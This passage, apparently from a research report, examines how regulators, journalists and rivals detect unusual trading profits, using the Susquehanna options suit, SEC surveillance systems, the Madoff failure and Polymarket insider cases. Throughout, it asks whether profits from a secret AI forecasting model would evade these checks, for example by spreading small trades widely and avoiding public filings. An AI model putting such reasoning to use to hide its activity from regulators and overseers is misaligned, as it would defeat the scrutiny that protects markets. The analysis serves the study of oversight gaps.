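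Citadel Securities, another large market maker, said it had lost about $28 million. It asked to join the suit on July 2, and the court allowed it to on July 10. According to Claims Journal's *Citadel Securities Asks to Join Susquehanna Insider-Trading Suit* (2026), one reason for joining was that any money Susquehanna recovered might leave less for Citadel Securities. The two firms' combined losses came to about $99 million, so most of the alleged profit came from two counterparties, and each had lost enough to make suing worthwhile. If the same losses had been spread across a hundred firms, at about $1 million each, probably none would have sued.

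#### From 310 accounts to 45 traders

Brokers responded quickly to the subpoenas. Interactive Brokers and a US subsidiary of UP Fintech supplied details of more than 280 accounts, and Futu's US clearing firm supplied about 30, according to Caixin's *小散被“误伤”？* (2026). Several account holders complained that the freeze was too broad, and the plaintiffs agreed at the end of July to narrow it.

Caixin's *富途老虎期权内幕交易案锁定45人 共获利1.55亿美元* (2026) describes how the plaintiffs then went through the accounts one by one. They looked at puts on either company that customers bought less than 30 days before expiry, from the start of May 7 until 4:33 a.m. New York time on May 22, when by their account the news became public. They kept the accounts whose timing, size and pattern of trading they thought public information couldn't reasonably explain.

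| Date in 2026 | Whom the plaintiffs were pursuing | Estimated profit |
|---|---|---|
| June 29 | Up to 100 unnamed traders | Over $100 million |
| July 27 | Holders of more than 310 accounts | $137 million |
| August 12 | 45 people with 47 accounts | $155 million |

The estimated profit rose even as the plaintiffs dropped at least 263 accounts, or about 85% of those they had first identified. Many of the dropped accounts probably belonged to small investors who happened to buy the right options. The large gains were highly concentrated. The 47 remaining accounts averaged $3.3 million each in profit, and Caixin's *富途老虎期权内幕交易案锁定账户超310个* (2026) reports that eight traders had made over $80 million between them.

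These figures are a warning to surveillance staff. Even with a known event, two small companies and a two-week window, a search for well-timed trades turned up mostly accounts that the plaintiffs later dropped. A search for accounts that had profited from a secret model would have no single event to start from.

#### The judge's doubts

On September 15, Judge Subramanian refused to keep the accounts frozen while the case went on. According to The Business Times' *Susquehanna insider trading case called into doubt by US judge* (2026), he noted that Susquehanna hadn't identified anyone who leaked the information and said there appeared to be other possible explanations for the trades. He also suggested that a sophisticated market maker might have been able to hedge.

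The CSRC had already told Bloomberg in July that market participants had long expected the move, and pointed to action it had taken against the two brokerages in 2022. An investor who had followed the story might well have bet on a crackdown for that reason. But an expectation dating back to 2022 doesn't explain why so many large bets arrived in the same two weeks, with so little time left to pay off. The CSRC also said it had notified both companies before it published the penalties, so some of their staff may have known in advance. The trades still look suspicious, but they are far from proof that a particular person passed on a secret.

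The judge's point about hedging is only partly convincing. Suppose a share stands at $100, and a market maker sells a put on 100 shares at a strike price of $80. It receives $1 per share, or $100, and hedges by shorting 10 shares. Before options trading opens the next day, bad news takes the share to $70. The put is now worth at least $10 per share, so the market maker has lost $900 on it and made only $300 on the short sale. It would have needed to short 30 shares to break even, and the larger short position would have lost money if the share had risen. Buying other puts would have given better protection, but the suspected traders were doing most of the buying in these options. Susquehanna could have raised its prices sooner or sold fewer options. If it suspected a leak before May 22, it evidently didn't act strongly enough to avoid the loss.

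On September 28, two weeks after the ruling, Susquehanna and Citadel Securities told the court they would drop the case, according to Caixin's *富途老虎期权内幕交易案大反转 两家做市商拟撤诉* (2026). In three months they had traced the trades to 45 people but had not proved why those people bought the options. No court decided whether there had been a leak.

The government inquiries don't end with the suit. Reports that the SEC was looking into the trades appeared within days of the complaint, and in mid-September The Business Times still described both the SEC and the Justice Department as investigating. Hong Kong's securities regulator questioned staff at a brokerage owned by the Chinese firm Huatai in August, possibly about these trades, according to 金融界's *华泰金控香港8月遭证监会调查 涉案47账户获利1.55亿美元* (2026). The CSRC promised to pay close attention but did not announce its own investigation. None of these reports mentions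 charges.

Nothing suggests that AI chose these trades. But if an operation had used a secret model to predict the crackdown from public documents and bought the same options, Susquehanna would have lost as much, noticed as quickly and probably made the same accusation. The court's subpoenas might have led it to the operation's accounts within weeks. But it would have been looking for a leak that didn't exist, and the people behind the operation might never have had to explain how they chose the trades. In the actual case, the plaintiffs had to show that inside information was behind the trades, and the case ended before any defendant had to prove another explanation.

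## How exchanges and regulators search trading records

Susquehanna knew which trades had cost it money, but it needed a court's help to find out who had made them. Regulators can search everyone's trades without waiting for a complaint. But because they are looking for crimes, they are much better at finding some kinds of profit than others.

### From an alert to an investigation

Suppose a takeover bid lifts a company's shares by 30% overnight. The exchange that lists the shares monitors trading as it happens, and its staff may have called the company before the announcement if the price was rising for no obvious reason. After the announcement, surveillance software compares the previous weeks' trading with normal activity in those shares and options, and produces an alert if the difference is large. FINRA does much of this work for the US exchanges, since each exchange has records only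 of the orders sent to it.

An analyst then looks for an innocent explanation, such as a press rumour, and can close the alert if there is one. Otherwise FINRA asks brokers to identify the buyers. It also asks the company for a history of the deal and a list of everyone who knew about it, including outside lawyers and bankers. It may then send the company the buyers' names and ask whether any of the insiders recognise them. The buyers may know nothing about the inquiry at this stage.

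FINRA can discipline only brokerage firms and their staff, so it refers other suspects to the SEC. SEC staff can start by asking for documents informally, but they need a formal order of investigation to issue subpoenas for phone records, emails and testimony under oath. In March 2025 the commissioners took back the enforcement director's power to approve these orders.

Figures for referrals and charges are easier to find than figures for alerts. FINRA referred more than 900 fraud and insider trading cases to the SEC and other authorities in 2018. The SEC received about 45,000 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in its 2024 financial year, and it has typically brought 30 to 50 insider trading cases a year. Most of those tips had nothing to do with insider trading, so the figures don't show how likely an alert is to lead to charges.

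In futures markets, exchanges again do the first round of surveillance, and the CFTC can combine their records with its daily large-trader reports. The CFTC brought 58 enforcement actions of all kinds in its 2024 financial year, down from 96 the year before, according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2024 Year End Update* (2025). Insider trading law is narrower in these markets. An oil company may generally trade futures on what it knows about its own production, so a developer could probably also trade legally on its own model's oil price forecasts.

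European Union law makes private firms responsible for more of the initial screening. Brokers and trading venues must look for possible insider dealing and manipulation, and when they reasonably suspect either, they must send their national regulator a suspicious transaction and order report without delay. The duty also covers orders that never led to a trade. EU law states that research based on public data is not in itself inside information, so a good forecast alone shouldn't justify a report, though a broker may mistake trading on a forecast for trading on leaked information.

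EU investment firms must also report their trades to regulators by the next working day, including a code for the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision. Regulators can therefore see when an algorithm chose a trade. Thousands of ordinary trading programs have these codes, so a code alone doesn't mark a trade as unusual.

### Starting from an event or from a trader

In the traditional search, as in the takeover example, investigators start from a piece of news and look for people who traded suspiciously beforehand. This works well for finding someone who makes one large, odd bet, but less well for finding someone who makes a modest profit on each of many deals, because no single trade stands out and a different analyst may review each deal.

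*SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading Investigations* (2019), an article by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes how the SEC added a second method. In 2010 it created the Market Abuse Unit, whose investigators start from traders and look for patterns across many securities. The unit's Analysis and Detection Center, a group of trading-data specialists, uses a system called ARTEMIS. By 2019 ARTEMIS combined about 10 billion records of share and option trades and ranked trades by several measures of suspicion that the SEC doesn't disclose. The agency has said it looks for "improbably successful trading across different securities over time".

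Once investigators have found a successful trader, they look for a source that could explain the success. Fei Yan, whose wife was an associate at a law firm, used an account in another name to trade ahead of two deals the firm was working on. The SEC found profitable trades in deals that involved the same law firm and traced them to him. In a 2017 case, the SEC used data analysis to find seven people who had traded ahead of 30 deals, even though they had used shell companies and self-deleting messages.

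This second search resembles the tests of luck described earlier, but in addition to daily returns, it uses information about what happened to each company after the trader bought its shares and who knew about it in advance.

### The Balli case, and why timing matters more than size

A November 2026 case shows that the SEC can notice small trading profits. According to Basis Desk's *SEC Charges Law Firm Worker in $55,000 Insider Case* (2026), which summarises the SEC's release, the agency accused Chetram Balli of trading ahead of mergers involving clients of the law firm where he worked. He allegedly did so at least eight times between May 2025 and October 2026 and made about $55,000, an average of less than $7,000 a trade. AiSeek's *SEC charges Chetram Balli with insider trading* (2026) adds that the case began in the Market Abuse Unit, which found the pattern in the Consolidated Audit Trail.

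Balli prepared documents at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, where he had worked since 1989 (Robert, 2026, *Former Cravath employee charged with insider trading*). Federal prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case and described the trading slightly differently, alleging at least five deals and more than $70,000 in profit. One of the deals was Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Days after the arrest, Balli was reportedly considering a guilty plea (Robert, 2026, *Former Cravath employee considers plea deal after insider trading charges*).

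A rough calculation shows why eight small trades can be strong evidence that a trader wasn't just lucky. Suppose 3% of listed companies receive a takeover bid each year. The chance that a share bought at random will attract a bid within the next ten trading days is then 3% × 10 ÷ 252, or about 0.12%. Someone who makes 100 such purchases has about one chance in six million of buying shortly before five bids, and about one in 1.5 trillion of buying shortly before eight. Among 100 million accounts that each made 100 such purchases, about 16 would do so five times by luck, and almost certainly none would do so eight times.

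Real investors don't buy at random. Some follow takeover rumours, and an investor ten times as likely as a random buyer to pick a target would buy ahead of eight bids about once in 35,000 attempts. Takeovers also come in waves within an industry. A sensible screen has to allow for these patterns, but the calculation doesn't include the amount of money. The share purchase in this report's first example made $200,000, more than three times Balli's alleged total, but there would be no reason for an insider trading screen to flag it unless news had caused the rise.

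Size matters more at other stages, because a large purchase is more likely to set off an event-based alert and a large profit makes a case more worth bringing. But the SEC also pursues small sums. The SEC says it settled with a trader named Ahuja over profits of about $65,000 in a case its Market Abuse Unit investigated. The SEC's *Mayur Baviskar* (2026) describes a settlement over only $6,078 of profit, though the offence was buying securities without the money to pay for them.

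The SEC also charged Balli quickly, within six weeks of the last alleged trade. Larger cases have often taken much longer. *SEC charges former Bank of America investment banker with insider trading* (Stempel, 2026) describes a tip that allegedly earned the banker's friend Gavin Wolfe $18.5 million in 2022. *SEC sues over $2.7 million in alleged insider trades from partner's laptop* (InvestmentNews, 2026) covers a retired footballer accused of trading on eight announcements. The SEC (2026) also charged 21 people over secrets that a lawyer allegedly took from large law firms.

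| Alleged source | Trading | Alleged profit | SEC charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document specialist at a law firm | May 2025 to October 2026 | About $55,000 | November 2026 |
| Partner's work laptop | February 2022 to October 2024 | About $2.7 million | June 2026 |
| Investment banker | Ahead of a February 2022 deal | $18.5 million | August 2026 |
| Lawyer and accomplices | 2018 to 2024 | Millions | May 2026 |

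These are allegations, and Wolfe and the banker deny them. The dates show when the SEC filed charges, not when it first noticed the trades, and a ring of 21 people takes longer to investigate than one employee. Still, the case with the smallest profit in the table led to charges fastest, so regulators may not reach the largest profits first.

### What the Consolidated Audit Trail adds

Before the Consolidated Audit Trail, regulators relied heavily on "blue sheets", named after the blue forms on which brokers once answered questions about trades. Brokers now answer electronically, but blue sheets cover only completed trades, and regulators have to request the data.

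The audit trail also records when a broker received an order, where the broker sent it, and any changes or cancellations. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) says the audit trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 600 billion per trading day. In July 2024, regulators announced that the system was complete, twelve years after the SEC adopted the rule requiring it.

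For a search that starts from a trader, the most useful addition is an anonymous customer ID that works across brokers:

1. A broker converts the customer's tax number into a coded value and sends only that value to a separate part of the system.
2. The system converts the value again to produce the customer ID.
3. The same tax number produces the same ID at every broker, so officials can follow one customer's trades across accounts and markets.
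4. To learn who the customer is, officials look up the account codes linked to the ID and ask the broker for the name.

The fourth step used to be easier. The original plan was to store names, addresses, birth dates and tax numbers, but the SEC grew more worried about hackers. It dropped the tax numbers in 2020, and the names, addresses and birth years of most US individuals in February 2025. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), issued on January 13, extended the change to companies and foreign individuals and provided for deleting the personal data already in the system.

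Officials can search for improbably successful trading without knowing customers' names. If the same anonymous customer keeps buying shares just before takeovers, officials can find the pattern and then ask for the name.

The change matters more for searches that begin with a known group of people. Earlier, a list of AI developers' employees made it much easier to rule out luck, but an official can't produce such a list from the audit trail. The official would have to go through blue sheets, the brokers' records that include a customer's employer. Similarly, a developer's trading subsidiary normally has its own tax number and therefore its own customer ID, so officials would need its brokers' ownership records to connect it to the developer.

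Despite their size, these databases give regulators an incomplete picture of a trader's profit. The audit trail leaves out futures, most swaps and private stakes. It also records trades rather than holdings, so officials have to reconstruct profits from what a customer bought and sold. If a customer bought shares on the US stock market and hedged them with a swap, the audit trail might show a large gain on the shares but not the loss on the swap that cancelled it out.

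The system's future is uncertain too. The SEC estimated in 2016 that it would cost about $56 million a year to run. The 2025 budget was over $248 million, though the exchanges and FINRA have since cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million. Roland (2026), in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, reported in August that the SEC planned to rescind the 2012 rule, change the funding and consider whether it had the resources to take over oversight itself. These changes would restructure the audit trail, not abolish it. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, counts the removal of personal data as progress, so the names seem unlikely to return soon.

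### Searches for suspicious returns

The SEC has also searched for suspiciously good returns. In March 2011 its enforcement director, Robert Khuzami, told Congress that the agency was checking hedge funds for "aberrational performance" and would look more closely at any that steadily beat market indices by 3%. The project, called the Aberrational Performance Inquiry, compared a fund's returns with its stated strategy and with other benchmarks.

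A 3% threshold is low. A fund with no skill whose return typically differs from the index by 10 percentage points a year has a 38% chance of beating the index by at least 3 points in any one year, and about a 6% chance of doing so three years running. Out of 5,000 such funds, about 280 would qualify by luck, so the rule could only have been a way to choose funds for a closer look.

In December 2011 the SEC announced cases from the project against three advisory firms and six people. It accused one firm, ThinkStrategy, of overstating a fund's results to make them look consistently positive and steady. It accused Michael Balboa, a former portfolio manager at another firm, of arranging false valuations for hard-to-price assets, and a jury later convicted him. In October 2012 the SEC filed what it called the seventh case from the project.

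These cases concerned false valuations, false claims and misuse of investors' money. Research supports using returns to look for this kind of fraud. *Suspicious Patterns in Hedge Fund Returns and the Risk of Fraud* (Bollen and Pool, 2012) found that funds facing legal or regulatory charges were more likely than others to have shown warning signs in their returns, such as unnatural smoothness.

#### Why the SEC missed Madoff

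Bernard Madoff's fraud was the main reason for the SEC's new interest in returns. Harry Markopolos, who worked at a Boston investment firm, had tried to reproduce Madoff's results and concluded that they were impossible. He warned the SEC in 2000, 2001 and 2005. His last memo, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, listed about thirty warning signs. Madoff claimed to own shares in large US companies and protect them with options, yet his returns barely changed when those shares fell. His strategy would also have needed more of certain options than existed.

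Markopolos offered two explanations. Madoff might have been front-running, meaning trading ahead of his brokerage customers' orders. Markopolos thought it far more likely that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money.

*Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), by the SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, found that the SEC had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. SEC staff never properly checked with an independent third party whether Madoff had made his trades. One examination team concentrated on front-running because that was its area of expertise. Examiners drafted a letter asking FINRA's predecessor for trading data but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review.

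The investigation that followed the 2005 memo came even closer to exposing Madoff. Staff asked the predecessor whether he held options on a particular date, learned that he didn't, and did not follow up. In May 2006 Madoff testified and gave them his account number at the clearing house that should have held the shares. He later told Kotz that he had expected a call to the clearing house to expose him within days. Instead, the staff had him register as an investment adviser and eventually closed the case.

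The SEC therefore had warnings for years and its staff made inquiries, but they didn't find the explanation even though Markopolos had given it to them, partly because they investigated an offence they knew well. Officials who investigate profits from a secret model might make the same mistake by concentrating on insider trading. A simple check of whether the trades took place would have exposed Madoff, but it would only reassure these officials, because the trades would be real.

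### How much illegal trading goes undetected

Enforcement cases show what regulators catch, but researchers have to estimate what they miss. Patel and Putniņš (2020), in *How Much Insider Trading Really Happens in Stock Markets?*, started from a collection of US prosecutions and this relationship:

chance of a prosecution = chance of insider trading × chance of prosecution if it happens

If 1% of takeovers lead to a prosecution for insider trading, it might occur in 2% of takeovers and be prosecuted half the time, or occur in 10% and be prosecuted a tenth of the time. Prosecution data alone can't show which is right. The study therefore used factors that should mainly affect either how often insider trading happens, such as how tempting the trade would be, or how often it is prosecuted, such as how easily regulators could detect it. It estimated that insider trading occurs before about one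 in five takeovers and one in twenty quarterly earnings announcements, and that there is at least four times as much of it as prosecutions show. The choice of factors is the study's weak point, because people who expect to get caught are also less likely to trade.

In *Informed Options Trading Prior to Takeover Announcements*, Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam (2019) compared options trading before 1,859 US takeovers from 1996 to 2012 with normal volumes for the same companies. About a quarter of the takeovers followed unusually heavy trading, particularly in short-dated options that would pay off if the share price jumped. They estimated that rumours, public news and other innocent causes were unlikely to explain more than half of this abnormal activity. The SEC had brought cases over options trading in only about 5% of the takeovers.

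This method doesn't depend on who got caught, but heavy trading isn't proof of a crime, because some of it may come from people who are good at predicting takeovers. Both studies also end before the SEC could use the completed audit trail, so the detection rate may have improved since. It has improved a lot if the Balli case is typical of what the agency can now do, but one case isn't enough to tell whether it is.

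Neither study measures how often regulators notice suspicious trades. Researchers would count a trade as undetected even if an analyst flagged it, FINRA referred it and the SEC spent a year on it before deciding that it couldn't prove a leak. Regulators therefore probably notice a larger share of unusual trades than they prosecute, perhaps a much larger one.

### Profits without a crime behind them

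Whether these searches would find a secret model depends mostly on what it predicts. Both kinds of search could find a model that repeatedly bought takeover targets shortly before the news, and its statistics would look more suspicious than Balli's. Investigators would then look for a leak.

Wolfe's defence shows how hard such a case can be to settle. He bought about $53 million of shares in one energy company, and they rose 36% after a takeover bid. The SEC points to his long friendship with a banker on the deal, while his lawyer says he had an "independent investment thesis", according to Stempel. Wolfe had been a senior banker in the same industry, so the claim isn't absurd. If a model had picked dozens of takeover targets whose deals were handled by several banks and law firms, investigators would have no such friendship to point to.

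The search for a common source could still lead investigators to an AI developer. If the lawyers and bankers on all those deals had used the developer's chatbot, investigators might suspect that the chatbot had read their documents. They would have the right company but might be wrong about how it made the money. Their suspicion would still give them a reason to demand records of what the model had read.

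A model that predicted small price changes across thousands of shares would be much harder to find. Its trades wouldn't cluster before announcements, and the companies it traded wouldn't share an adviser. Regulators could in principle use the audit trail to estimate every customer's trading profits in listed shares and options, then rank the results. Market makers would fill the top of the list, and the rest would include many customers who had been lucky. Regulators could remove the known firms, wait another year to see who repeated the performance, and then ask brokers about the unfamiliar names that remained.

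That would be a search for profitable traders without evidence of a crime. The SEC's release describes officials running customer searches for "a specific regulatory purpose", and it isn't clear that a search prompted only by someone's profits would qualify. Hester Peirce, the commissioner who wanted deeper cuts to Form PF, has defended people's right to trade "unwatched absent suspicion of wrongdoing", as quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues Concept Release to Review CAT and Trade Data Collection*. A government that wanted to search trading records for signs of undisclosed AI would have to answer that objection and give the regulator a clear mandate for the search.

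## How journalists, rivals and public records bring profits to light

Journalists and rival traders don't need a legal mandate to look for large profits, but they can't compel anyone to answer their questions. They have uncovered many such profits through disclosures that companies had to make for unrelated reasons, such as borrowing money.

### Accounts, bond documents, lawsuits and tax

XTX Markets is private, but British law requires its British companies to publish accounts. On April 3, 2026, three months after the year ended, Chmiel reported that the three main ones had made a combined net profit of £1.71 billion in 2025. But Endole's company-data page, *XTX Markets Trading Limited*, lists September 30, 2026 as one company's deadline, so a profit made in January 2025 could have stayed out of public view for almost 21 months.

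British accounts can also show how few people earned the money. City AM's *Alex Gerko’s XTX paid more than £500m in corporation tax in 2025* puts XTX's full-time staff at fewer than 200, or more than £8 million of profit per employee. Other filings showed who received the money. *XTX Markets’ Alex Gerko Earns £682 Million as Profits Jump 54%* (Kirui, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that 30 traders shared another £597 million for 2024. A ten-person operation that made £1 billion through a British company would have to publish both its headcount and its profit. A private American company usually doesn't have to publish accounts.

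Jane Street is a private American firm, and its results are known mainly because it borrows. In April 2024 it showed its figures to potential buyers of its bonds, and reporters obtained the documents. According to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Scores $10.6 Billion Trading Haul*, the firm had trading revenue of $10.6 billion and adjusted earnings of $7.4 billion in 2023. The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024) adds that the documents included plans to expand in options. The firm has kept borrowing, and The DESK's *Jane Street launches giant bond issuance* describes a $14.6 billion issue in August 2026.

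Lenders want to know whether a profit will recur, so they often learn something about its source. Jane Street told investors that stakes in private companies and funds had added about $830 million to one quarter's trading revenue, about 12% of the total. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reported this two months after the quarter ended. Sen attributes part of the firm's 2026 results to "medium-frequency" strategies, which hold positions for minutes to days, but that label would also fit a hidden model's trades. An operation that never borrowed would have no bond investors to whom it had to explain its profits.

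Lawsuits over departing staff can expose how much a single strategy earns. In April 2024 Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium and two traders who had left to join it, accusing them of taking a secret options strategy. Within days, court proceedings revealed that the strategy traded Indian options and had made about $1 billion in 2023. The parties settled that December.

Tax disputes reveal profits much more slowly. Finance Magnates' *XTX Markets* lists a UK Supreme Court appeal in June 2025 by XTX's founder, Alex Gerko, and 12 other former GSA Capital traders over a £22.5 million bill on deferred trading profits. At a tax rate of 45%, that implies profits of about £50 million. Gerko had left GSA about ten years earlier. The dispute over Renaissance's Medallion fund also became public long after the trades. The tax authority may learn of a profit much sooner, because British companies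 with annual profits above £20 million generally pay corporation tax in instalments during the year. However, it must keep this information confidential.

Reporters also read funds' quarterly holdings reports, but the way Form 13F values options can mislead them. In November 2025, 34 days after the quarter ended, Michael Burry's fund filed a form that valued its options against the software company Palantir at $912 million. News reports repeated the figure, and Burry replied that he had spent $9.2 million on them.

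### Why rivals often learn first

Jane Street also alleged in its complaint against Millennium that its profits from the strategy had fallen by about half in March 2024, the month after the traders left. Firms that exploit the same mispricing share the profits from it, so a firm can notice a newcomer's success through a drop in its own results.

How soon a rival can be sure depends on how steady its profits were. Suppose a strategy's profits halve while its volatility stays the same. By the formula used earlier, the shortfall reaches a test statistic of 3 after (6 ÷ annual Sharpe ratio)² years:

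| Rival's annual Sharpe ratio before | Time to confirm that profits have halved |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 23 trading days |
| 10 | just over four months |
| 3 | four years |

A high-speed trading firm could therefore detect the effect of a secret competing model within weeks. It would learn only that something had changed, however, because strategies also become less profitable as markets change. A fund that picks shares for the long term might never be able to distinguish the new competitor's effect from an ordinary run of poor results.

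Rivals can learn more through hiring and from brokers. Recruiters and job candidates tell firms who is paying unusually well, and new hires know what worked at their previous employer. If an AI developer suddenly recruited traders and bought exchange data, the firms that lost those traders would probably talk about it. Brokers may also pass on information, given the evidence described earlier that their other clients trade alongside well-informed ones. Rivals who learn of a profitable strategy generally want to copy it rather than publicise it, and Jane Street went to court only when it believed it was losing money.

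### Markets whose trades anyone can read

Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. Its main platform records trades on a public blockchain, a shared database that anyone can copy. A "Yes" share pays about $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 25 cents implies a 25% chance. An observer can work from a trade towards a person:

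1. The blockchain shows which wallet (a numbered account) bought how many shares, at what price and when.
2. Once the event is settled, the profit on shares held to the end is the number of winning shares times $1, minus what the wallet paid.
3. Wallets that receive money from the same source, bet at the same moments or send their winnings to the same place may belong to one person.
4. To find that person, investigators usually need a company that exchanges cryptocurrency for ordinary money and has checked its customers' identities.

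As InGame notes, the wallets on both sides of a trade are visible, but their owners' identities typically are not. Anyone can calculate a wallet's profit within hours. Linking several wallets to one trader takes judgement, and identifying that trader usually takes legal power.

### The Polymarket election trader

A Frenchman who called himself Théo began betting on Donald Trump's election in August 2024. Other traders noticed before the press did, and he told The Wall Street Journal that they backed away from quoting prices when he was buying through his account, Fredi9999. He opened three more accounts in September and October. On October 18 the newspaper reported that four accounts were systematically buying Trump contracts and that the same cryptocurrency exchange had funded all four.

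Six days later, Polymarket said it had identified the person behind the accounts as a French national with a background in finance, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Says Trump Whale Identified as French Trader* (2024). Polymarket had contacted him and concluded that he was betting on his own view of the election. He also emailed the Journal. To check that he was the trader, a reporter asked him to bet on whether Taylor Swift would announce a pregnancy, and one of the four accounts placed that bet minutes later. He never gave the newspaper his real name.

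The first estimates of his profit missed about half of it because they covered only the four accounts then known. The day after the election, Fortune (2024) reported about $40 million from those accounts. The Block then reported that the analysis firm Chainalysis had linked nine accounts to him. By November 7 the count was as many as 11 and the profit more than $85 million, according to Bloomberg's *New Analysis Boosts Trump Whale’s Polymarket Haul to $85 Million* (2024). AFP explains that the accounts received money, placed bets and emptied at the same times.

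France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, took action against Polymarket rather than Théo. It said on November 7 that it was examining the platform (CoinDesk, *French Regulator Says It's 'Examining' Polymarket*, 2024), and by early December Polymarket had stopped accepting French players (Pollard, *Polymarket bows to ANJ command closing French service*, 2024). Users got round the restriction, and in July 2026 the ANJ ordered internet providers to block the site (ANJ, *Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026).

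The Free Press reports that he got his edge by paying the polling firm YouGov to ask people in three swing states whom they expected their neighbours to vote for. He thought this would reveal Trump supporters who wouldn't admit their own preference. The pollster who ran it didn't know about the bets. This is the closest known parallel to a secret forecasting model. Outsiders could follow his trades in great detail on the blockchain but couldn't see the forecast behind them, and the reporting on his method relied on what he chose to tell.

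The case also shows how small these markets are. Théo held about 25% of the contracts on Trump winning the Electoral College and over 40% of those on Trump winning the popular vote, and he couldn't have sold without crashing the price. An operation that wanted to make billions would have to do most of its trading in markets whose records the public can't read.

### The Maduro bets

Early on January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning, a political researcher, Tyson Brody, noticed that a week-old Polymarket account, Burdensome-Mix, had become the largest holder of "Yes" shares on Maduro leaving office by the end of January. His post about it spread quickly, according to *An anonymous Polymarket trader made $400,000 betting on Maduro’s downfall* (Schwartz, 2026).

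The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) reconstructs the trades. The account bought more than 436,000 shares for about $32,538, an average of 7.4 cents each. It bought over half of them between 8:30 and 10 p.m. on January 2. President Trump announced the capture at 4:21 the next morning, and within four minutes the price rose from 37.5 cents to 95.5 cents. The contract paid out before 7:15, for a profit of more than $404,000, or about 12 times the stake.

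Up to one in 13 fairly priced bets could return as much, but the account's age, dominant position and timing made it suspicious. Even so, Daniel Taylor, who studies insider trading at the Wharton School, warned in NPR (2026) that suspicious trades are easier to spot in hindsight than in real time.

Amateurs then tried to name the trader and got it wrong. CryptoPotato's *Maduro Bet Controversy* recounts that one analyst claimed a "99% match" with a co-founder of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump. The match relied on similar sums moving through an exchange about a day apart. The analysis firm Bubblemaps replied that the same assumptions produced about 20 other matches, according to Whale Alert's *Bubblemaps refutes viral claim linking large Polymarket ‘Yes’ bet to WLFI cofounder* (2026). Even if one of those 21 wallets had been the trader's, the average chance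 for each would have been less than 5%. Chainalysis couldn't name the trader either, but it told NPR that the account was cashing out through US exchanges.

The trader could be identified most easily through those exchanges. The CFTC's complaint traces $35,000 from the personal bank account of Gannon Van Dyke, an Army special forces soldier, to an account he had opened at a US exchange in 2017, and from there to Polymarket. Fortune (2026) reports that Polymarket said it had found someone trading on classified information and alerted the Justice Department, but does not give the date of the alert. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that Van Dyke helped plan the raid and, three days after it, asked Polymarket to delete his account.

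On January 9, within a week of the raid, Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill to restrict government employees' bets, and Representative Dina Titus wrote to Polymarket asking about its safeguards. Prosecutors and the CFTC announced their cases on April 23, 110 days after the raid. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty. In October his lawyers argued that the contracts were gambling, not regulated swaps, but the judge appeared sceptical, according to Fisher's *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (2026). ABC News' *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reports that the defence was also disputing whether the trial, due to start on December 7, should be held in New York. It would be the first US trial for insider trading on a prediction market, according to ABC Audio's *Tentative trial date set for soldier* (2026).

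Van Dyke may not have been the only one. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported that several new accounts had together turned about $60,000 into more than $630,000 on the same market. The profit alleged in the charges against him is roughly 70% of what those accounts made.

### How fast each route works

| Route | Case | What became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | Maduro bets | Over $400,000 profit | Hours |
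| Blockchain | Election trader | Over $85 million profit | Two days after the election; the bets, about two months after they began |
| Quarterly holdings | Burry's options | $912 million position that cost $9.2 million | 34 days after quarter end |
| Company accounts | XTX | £1.71 billion profit | Three months after year end |
| Bond documents | Jane Street | $10.6 billion revenue | Under four months after year end |
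| Lawsuit | Jane Street and Millennium | About $1 billion from one strategy | Under four months after year end |
| Blockchain | Biden pardon bets | About $300,000 profit | About 15 months |
| Tax dispute | Former GSA traders | £22.5 million tax bill | About ten years |

Public trading records can go unexamined. At the end of Joe Biden's presidency, two Polymarket accounts won every bet they placed on pardons. The trades were public throughout, but the story appeared only in April 2026, in NPR's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026). Bubblemaps had run pattern-matching software over every account in one of the markets and found that both accounts sent their profits to the same wallet.

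### What the press reacts to

The size of a profit explains surprisingly little about how much attention it attracts. The financial press covered XTX's billions as a routine story, while a profit of $400,000 led to a bill in Congress within a week.

A comparison within Polymarket is fairer. Before the Maduro raid, someone made nearly $1 million by correctly betting on 22 of 23 of Google's most-searched terms of 2025, according to NPR. That was more than twice the Maduro profit, and the record is arguably more suspicious than one winning position. Yet Four Pillars says the Maduro bet drew far more attention than earlier suspected insider trades, and attributes this to its apparent link to a covert state operation.

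The political link can't fully explain the difference in attention, because the pardon bets had one too and earned a similar sum. The Maduro account stood out more because it was the largest holder of a contract that many people were suddenly looking at. More people may also have been watching Polymarket by 2026. Théo's bets attracted attention before he had made any profit, because they were large enough to move the odds on a presidential election.

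Percentage returns seem to attract attention mainly when a person or fund advertises them, as Situational Awareness did. Headlines gave Théo's enormous profit in dollars, though he at most roughly tripled his money. Anonymity also made people want to find out who Théo and Burdensome-Mix were, whereas knowing that a trader is Jane Street readily explains almost any profit.

There are too few cases to separate these influences properly. The best guess is that a link to a dramatic public event brings the fastest coverage, and that the size of the profit matters most when the trader is unknown. A secret model that made $1 billion from thousands of small trades in ordinary shares would have no link to a dramatic event and quite possibly no visible trader.

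### The profits nobody reported

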